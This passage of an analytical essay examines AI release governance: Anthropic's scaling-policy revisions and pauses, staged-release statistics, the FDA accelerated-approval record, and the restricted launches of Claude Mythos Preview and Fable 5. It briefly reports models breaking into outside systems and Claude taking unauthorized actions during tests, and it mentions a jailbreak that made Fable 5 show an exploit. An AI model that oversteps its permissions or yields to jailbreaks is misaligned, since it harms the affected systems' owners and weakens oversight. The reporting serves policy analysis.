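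Anthropic still declared the threshold met a few months after this change. In a securities filing of 10 November, it said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that if a company waits for benchmark results, its safety decision could lag behind the research it was supposed to govern. But a decision based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts private.

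### Pausing without an obligation

Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove all risk. In 2026, models from Anthropic and other companies broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. After incidents involving Claude, Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. A pause with set criteria is more useful than an open-ended one because everyone knows what would end it.

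OpenAI also paused some of its work in August. Fortune (2026) describes new monitoring tools at the company that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calls the pause a positive sign. She considers the length of a delay less important than whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to.

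Anthropic went further in November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the decision, and the company said it would wait longer if necessary. A later version of the story, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), puts the start of pretraining in January at the earliest.

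Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up half of it. Investors didn't seem worried, however. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading can't establish what a pause costs, but it doesn't support the idea that investors would immediately punish one.

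Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Under a rule that covers only public release, a company could withhold a model from customers for a year while using it to build a more dangerous one.

These decisions are some evidence that a company can hold back without a promise that forces it to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down but rejects a full stop. Amodei thinks a stop would be infeasible, would sacrifice large benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The essay also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development. Such laws would force Anthropic's competitors to slow down as well, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping the unilateral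 pause.

### Was a promise broken?

Critics disagree with Anthropic about the change in version 3.0. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the original pause as the only commitment that bound the company, and argues that Anthropic removed it once it had become expensive. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic replaced explicit references to pausing with softer language. PC Gamer's criticism goes a little too far, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already had an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and two of these involve a delay in the current version.

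An earlier section suggested checking whether a developer's revisions always go in the same direction. The table sorts Anthropic's changes by their effect on when the company must hold a model back and on how much outsiders and staff can see.

| Version | Main changes | Conditions for holding back | Openness and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Drops tests fixed in advance; adds a threshold for AI research | Mixed | Tighter |
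| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests early | Mixed | Little change |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the security standard | Looser | Little change |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the unilateral pause; adds Risk Reports and outside review | Looser | Tighter |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold and the freedom to pause | Little change | Little change |
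| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve reviewers | Little change | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | Little change |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold; requires disclosure of redactions; guarantees full reports to only 200 staff | Looser | Mixed |

No revision clearly tightened the conditions for holding a model back, although versions 2.0 and 2.1 added thresholds for dangers that the first policy didn't cover. Anthropic mostly became more open. Its commitment has gradually shifted from stopping towards explaining why it didn't stop. The explanations are valuable, and METR needed them to criticise the company's evidence in such detail, but neither a Risk Report nor a critical review of one prevents a release.

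Anthropic says it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels because it expected to be unable to meet them alone. As far as outsiders know, the old policy had not blocked the release of any model. The timing has an advantage, because the company couldn't choose a new limit to suit a particular model's results. It also means that nobody found out whether the company would have kept its old promise.

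Anthropic's reason for the change is partly convincing, because a rule that requires security nobody can achieve will block every model that needs it. But blocking every model doesn't prove the rule is wrong. The insulin algorithm's 32 refusals out of 32, for example, were all correct. If nobody can protect a model well enough, it may be right not to build it.

Whether a pause by Anthropic would make the world safer depends on how other companies would act as they continued without it. If Anthropic's models accounted for one unit of catastrophic risk and its competitors' models for three, a pause would remove one unit. But it would make the world less safe if it raised the competitors' risk by more than a third, for example because they faced less pressure to be careful. Anthropic assumes that this effect could be large but gives no estimate in its announcement, and it has a reason to overestimate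 the effect because it profits from continuing.

A narrower change might have dealt with the impossible requirements while keeping more of the promise. Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and allowed an exception only if an outside body publicly agreed that a unilateral pause would do more harm than good. Its rule that the board and the Trust must approve decisions based on competitors' risk is a partial step toward this, but both are part of the company's own governance. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate.

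Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision, so the promise to pause that it is accused of breaking was never legally binding. But people relied on the policy. Some may have joined the company because of it, and lawmakers used policies like it as a model. A promise that a company can withdraw before keeping it becomes hard gives them little protection, even if the company does so openly and for good reasons.

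Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still in force on 2 December 2026, when the company last updated its policy page. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If that framework states in advance what would start a pause and what evidence would end it, outsiders will again be able to check whether Anthropic keeps its commitments.

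## Limited and conditional release instead of refusal

A developer can release a model to a few people or for a few purposes, instead of withholding it or releasing it to everyone. It can then widen or withdraw access depending on what happens. The FDA has approved some drugs in a similar way since 1992, and Anthropic tried this approach with its most capable model in 2026.

A limited release lets some users benefit early and produces evidence from real use. But the Seldonian guarantee doesn't cover it, because a developer who gives an unsafe model to 100 people has still released an unsafe model. To keep a guarantee, the developer has to count the limited release as a release or limit something else, such as the total number of failures.

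### Setting the cap and the rule for widening

A limit on total failures leads directly to a cap on use:

cap on uses = failures the developer will accept / upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

Suppose a model has passed 3,000 tests without a failure. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A developer who will accept ten failures can then allow 10,000 uses. If those are clean too, the record grows to 13,000, the bound falls to about 2.3 in 10,000, and the next cap is about 43,000 uses. Four clean stages would take the model past a million uses. (This assumes that the tests resemble real use. A plan that continues after a failure also needs the correction for repeated checks described earlier.)

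Few models would stay clean for that long. The table shows what to expect from one that truly fails once in 10,000 uses.

| Uses | Failures expected | Chance of no failures | Upper confidence bound after a typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 30 in 10,000 (no failures) |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 2.6 in 10,000 (3 failures) |
| 1 million | 100 | practically 0% | 1.2 in 10,000 (100 failures) |

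A stage of 1,000 uses can reliably reveal only frequent failures. A model that failed once in 1,000 uses, rather than once in 10,000, would still have a 37% chance of getting through that stage without a failure. A million uses would measure the failure rate precisely, but even at the lower rate, about 100 people would experience a failure.

The developer should fix the rule for widening access before the first use, for the same reason that it should fix a harm limit before a safety test. If the limit is 5 failures in 10,000 uses, one possible rule is to allow up to 30,000 uses, stop if a ninth failure occurs, and otherwise widen access. A model exactly at the limit would pass about 4% of the time, and the model in the table would pass more than 99% of the time. A model with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 is also safe by this limit but would pass only about 46% of the time, so staged release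 doesn't eliminate false refusals.

The rule also limits the damage from a very bad model. A model that failed 20 times in 10,000 uses would reach its ninth failure after about 4,500 uses on average, whereas a full release to a million people would cause about 2,000 failures if each person used it once.

All of this depends on someone noticing the failures, and noticing them quickly. If staff hear about only a fifth of them, a model exactly at the limit will appear to have about 3 failures in 30,000 uses instead of 15, and it will pass more than 99% of the time. If the very bad model has 1,000 uses a day and staff learn of each failure a week late, about 14 more will happen before anyone can act on the ninth. A chatbot's wrong answer about a drug dose may never lead to a complaint, so a developer may have to check a random sample of conversations instead of waiting for reports.

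Finally, someone must be able and willing to withdraw the model. By that stage, the developer is earning money from it and customers have built their work around it. Withdrawal is more likely if the conditions for it are written down in advance, especially if an outside body can enforce them.

### When one failure is too many

A cap reduces the number of failures but not their severity. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the model in the table has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first 1,000 uses. Failures at this stage can't serve as a warning, because the first one would be the catastrophe. Counting near misses would help, but only if someone knows how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

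Staged release also fails if the developer can't undo it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so the developer can no longer limit the model's use or withdraw it. The developer could offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights later if that goes well. This is better than publishing immediately, but the evidence would come from a model with its safeguards on, and people who have the weights can remove them.

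Competition authorities have a similar problem with mergers, since separating merged companies is expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model an activity whose effects on others become clear only after it starts and which is costly to undo. They work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to revisit its decision. If undoing something costs more than the harm it would prevent, later evidence can't change what the regulator does, so everything depends on the initial approval. Published model weights are an extreme case because they can't be recalled.

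### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

How strict the initial approval should be depends partly on whether the product can be withdrawn later. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) model this in *Regulation with Experimentation*. Before a product is introduced, someone pays for experiments and then either adopts the product or abandons it. After adoption, people keep learning about it, perhaps at a different speed, and withdraw it if enough bad news accumulates. The paper compares three ways to regulate this process: approval before sale, withdrawal afterwards, and making the developer pay for harm.

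Henry and colleagues conclude that whenever a regulator requires approval, the standard for approval should be lenient. This fits the earlier example, in which being able to withdraw an unsafe model after a month raised the acceptable chance of danger from 9% to 71%. A strict standard also prevents people from finding out what can only be learned from using the model.

Henry and colleagues' conclusion about liability depends on how much a product benefits people other than its developer. Suppose a developer would earn 10 from a product with an expected harm of 20. If other people would gain 100, the release would be worth 90 to society, but a developer who had to pay for all the harm would lose 10 and wouldn't release it. Henry and colleagues would protect such products from lawsuits. If other people would gain only 5, the release would do more harm than good, and liability would rightly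 prevent it.

Some medical devices seem to have become safer when their makers lost protection from lawsuits, which is a reason for caution about protecting AI developers from liability. Such protection makes more sense if a regulator will withdraw a harmful product promptly. Otherwise, the developer has little reason to look for problems after release.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) make a similar proposal for AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They consider taxing AI developers for the harm they are likely to cause, but find that a tax doesn't give the best result, because developers disagree with the regulator about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. A developer who is wrongly confident that a model is safe would release it and expect to pay little. In their alternative, the regulator first decides whether a model can go straight to the public or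 must start in a sandbox, a restricted trial. The regulator then uses the trial's results to choose between public release and withdrawal. In their analysis, this gives the best possible outcome for society, though a sandbox that revealed nothing about the real risks would only add a delay.

### The record of accelerated approval

All these arguments for lenient approval assume that the later evidence arrives and that someone acts on it. The FDA's accelerated approval programme has tested both assumptions for more than 30 years. A drug for a serious condition can go on sale if it improves a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they don't.

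The FDA granted 344 accelerated approvals between June 1992 and December 2024, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, which counts each use of a drug separately.

| Outcome by the end of 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to full approval | 189 | 55% |
| Withdrawn | 45 | 13% |
| Still waiting for an answer | 110 | 32% |

Most of the unresolved approvals were recent, but 23 were more than five years old. Of the resolved ones, 81% received full approval. The final share may be lower, because companies with good results have a strong incentive to report them quickly.

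In mid-2026 IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reported newer FDA data on cancer drugs, which make up most of the programme. The data show 125 uses with a verified benefit and 56 still unresolved.

However, a "verified" benefit doesn't always mean that patients live longer or feel better. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, cite a study of cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed the growth of tumours. Of those that later received full approval, a third had improved neither survival nor quality of life. Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* reports a similar result after five years of follow-up. Some of these drugs may still extend lives. In many trials, patients in the comparison group can switch to the new drug when their cancer gets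 worse, which makes a difference in survival harder to detect.

However, Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. That averages about three and a half months each, although some patients probably gained much more and others nothing.

#### Late trials

In 2022, government inspectors found that 104 drugs had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that trials for 35 of them had missed their original completion dates. In the most recent count, *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, one of them by almost five years. The two counts used different methods, so they don't prove that the problem has shrunk.

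Conditional release can delay the evidence, because once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. So the longer a company waits to start the trial, the harder it becomes to finish.

Congress dealt with this in 2022 by letting the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before accelerated approval. Under the agency's guidance, that means the company has begun enrolling patients, set a realistic completion date and shown that it is making progress. Companies must now report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. The reform also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

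#### Withdrawals that happen and withdrawals that don't

The FDA has become much more willing to withdraw accelerated approvals for cancer drugs. It withdrew six between 1999 and 2021, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 since then. IntuitionLabs lists three more in the spring and early summer of 2026, two of them for Tazverik, whose confirmatory trial had revealed a safety problem. The increase began before the reform law, when the FDA started reviewing old approvals in 2021, so the law wasn't the only cause.

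Companies usually agree to withdraw a drug when the FDA asks, and only three have contested the request. The case over Avastin for breast cancer took 11 months, and the one over Makena for preterm birth took 30. The third, over Pepaxto, took seven months under the new procedure, though one case isn't much evidence that the procedure is faster.

Withdrawing a drug is harder when patients want it. The FDA gave the gene therapy Elevidys, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, accelerated approval in 2023. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal, but the agency granted full approval anyway for children who could still walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that the drug's maker, Sarepta, stop shipping it. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA let shipments resume for children who can walk.

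An earlier Sarepta drug, Exondys 51, shows how the entry standard can weaken. Patients with the disease lack a muscle protein, and key FDA staff thought a drug was unlikely to help unless it restored at least 10% of the normal level. Exondys 51 restored less than 1%, but the FDA approved it in 2016. Sarepta missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers had voted against ordinary approval because the evidence of benefit was too weak. This should worry anyone designing a staged release, because a conditional route is meant for products with promising early evidence. If products that have failed the strict test can use it too, it becomes a way to approve products that should have been refused.

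Abolishing the conditional route wouldn't necessarily make approval stricter, though. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study whose authors worry that the FDA has been giving some cancer drugs immediate full approval based on surrogate endpoints. The makers of those drugs never have to run the confirmatory trial.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

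On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous for general release. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

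Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It made wider release of models of this class conditional on progress on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable model, where a mistake would matter less. But it didn't state how well the safeguards would have to work, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had met the condition.

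#### What the limited stage revealed

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks, according to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. Of those checked, 1,587 (91%) were real, but only 1,094 (62%) were as serious as the model had estimated.

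Fixing the flaws was much slower. By 22 May, 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had a patch. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A laboratory test would probably not have revealed this bottleneck, which is useful to know about before millions of people have the same tool.

But the stage provided little evidence about misuse. The partners were companies defending their own systems, so we can't use their record to estimate how often a member of the public would try to attack someone else's system, or how often an attempt would succeed. In the earlier calculations, the failure rate was the same at every stage, but here the cap kept out the people most likely to cause a failure.

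#### What outside reviewers found

Two outside reviews support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, with qualifications. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

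Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

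#### Who was left out

Anthropic's choice of partners determined who could protect themselves first. Some American banks had access, but European ones didn't. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that the president of Germany's central bank said in April that all relevant institutions should have the model, to avoid distorting competition. Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026) reports a similar appeal from the bank's chief supervisor. A limited release of a chatbot mostly delays a benefit for excluded users, but those excluded from Mythos Preview also faced a growing danger, since other companies were likely to build similar models.

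Widening access was also difficult. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). In June, after several weeks of talks with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

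A handful of people in a private online forum also gained unauthorized access to the model despite the cap, on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). A developer that relies on a cap needs to know who is using the model as well as how many people it has invited.

### The general release of Claude Fable 5

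On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop the safeguards a general release would need. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards it described as robust enough. Anthropic had been working on them for months and had doubled the staff on them in the final month, so the work wasn't necessarily rushed. But without a standard fixed in advance, nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards had improved enough or Anthropic had lowered its requirements.

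Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which stayed restricted to selected partners. When classifiers in Fable 5 detect a request about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. However, most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model, including those from researchers with harmless purposes.

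This limits the release by type of request instead of by user, and people can still use a fallback. It also requires a way to measure failures, so Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days to look for attacks that no single conversation would reveal. Some business customers disliked this retention.

The tests before launch focused on universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Outside testers in a bug bounty programme found none in over 1,000 hours. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief testing, which suggests that a determined attacker with more time might have succeeded.

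#### A withdrawal after three days

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the directive was based on a narrow jailbreak, and that withdrawing models for such a reason would stop nearly all releases across the industry. The company later tested other models and found that even much weaker ones could produce the same exploit. If that finding is right, the suspension removed little danger while keeping a product from hundreds of millions of people.

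Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, US government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards found both extremely strong.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on servers the developer controls, whereas withdrawing Pepaxto took seven months. However, nobody had agreed on what should trigger a withdrawal. The government treated the jailbreak as a reason to withdraw the model immediately, and Anthropic treated it as a minor fault to fix while the model stayed in use. Afterwards, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds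 of attack the technique helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Such a scale could have settled the argument in June if both sides had accepted it beforehand.

Restricted access has lasted well beyond the trial period. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released upgraded models in September, Fable 5.1 was open to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners. In October the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the one that suits their work. Perhaps no amount of evidence can justify giving everyone an ability that helps both attackers and defenders. The practical question is then how a small hospital or a foreign bank can qualify for access.
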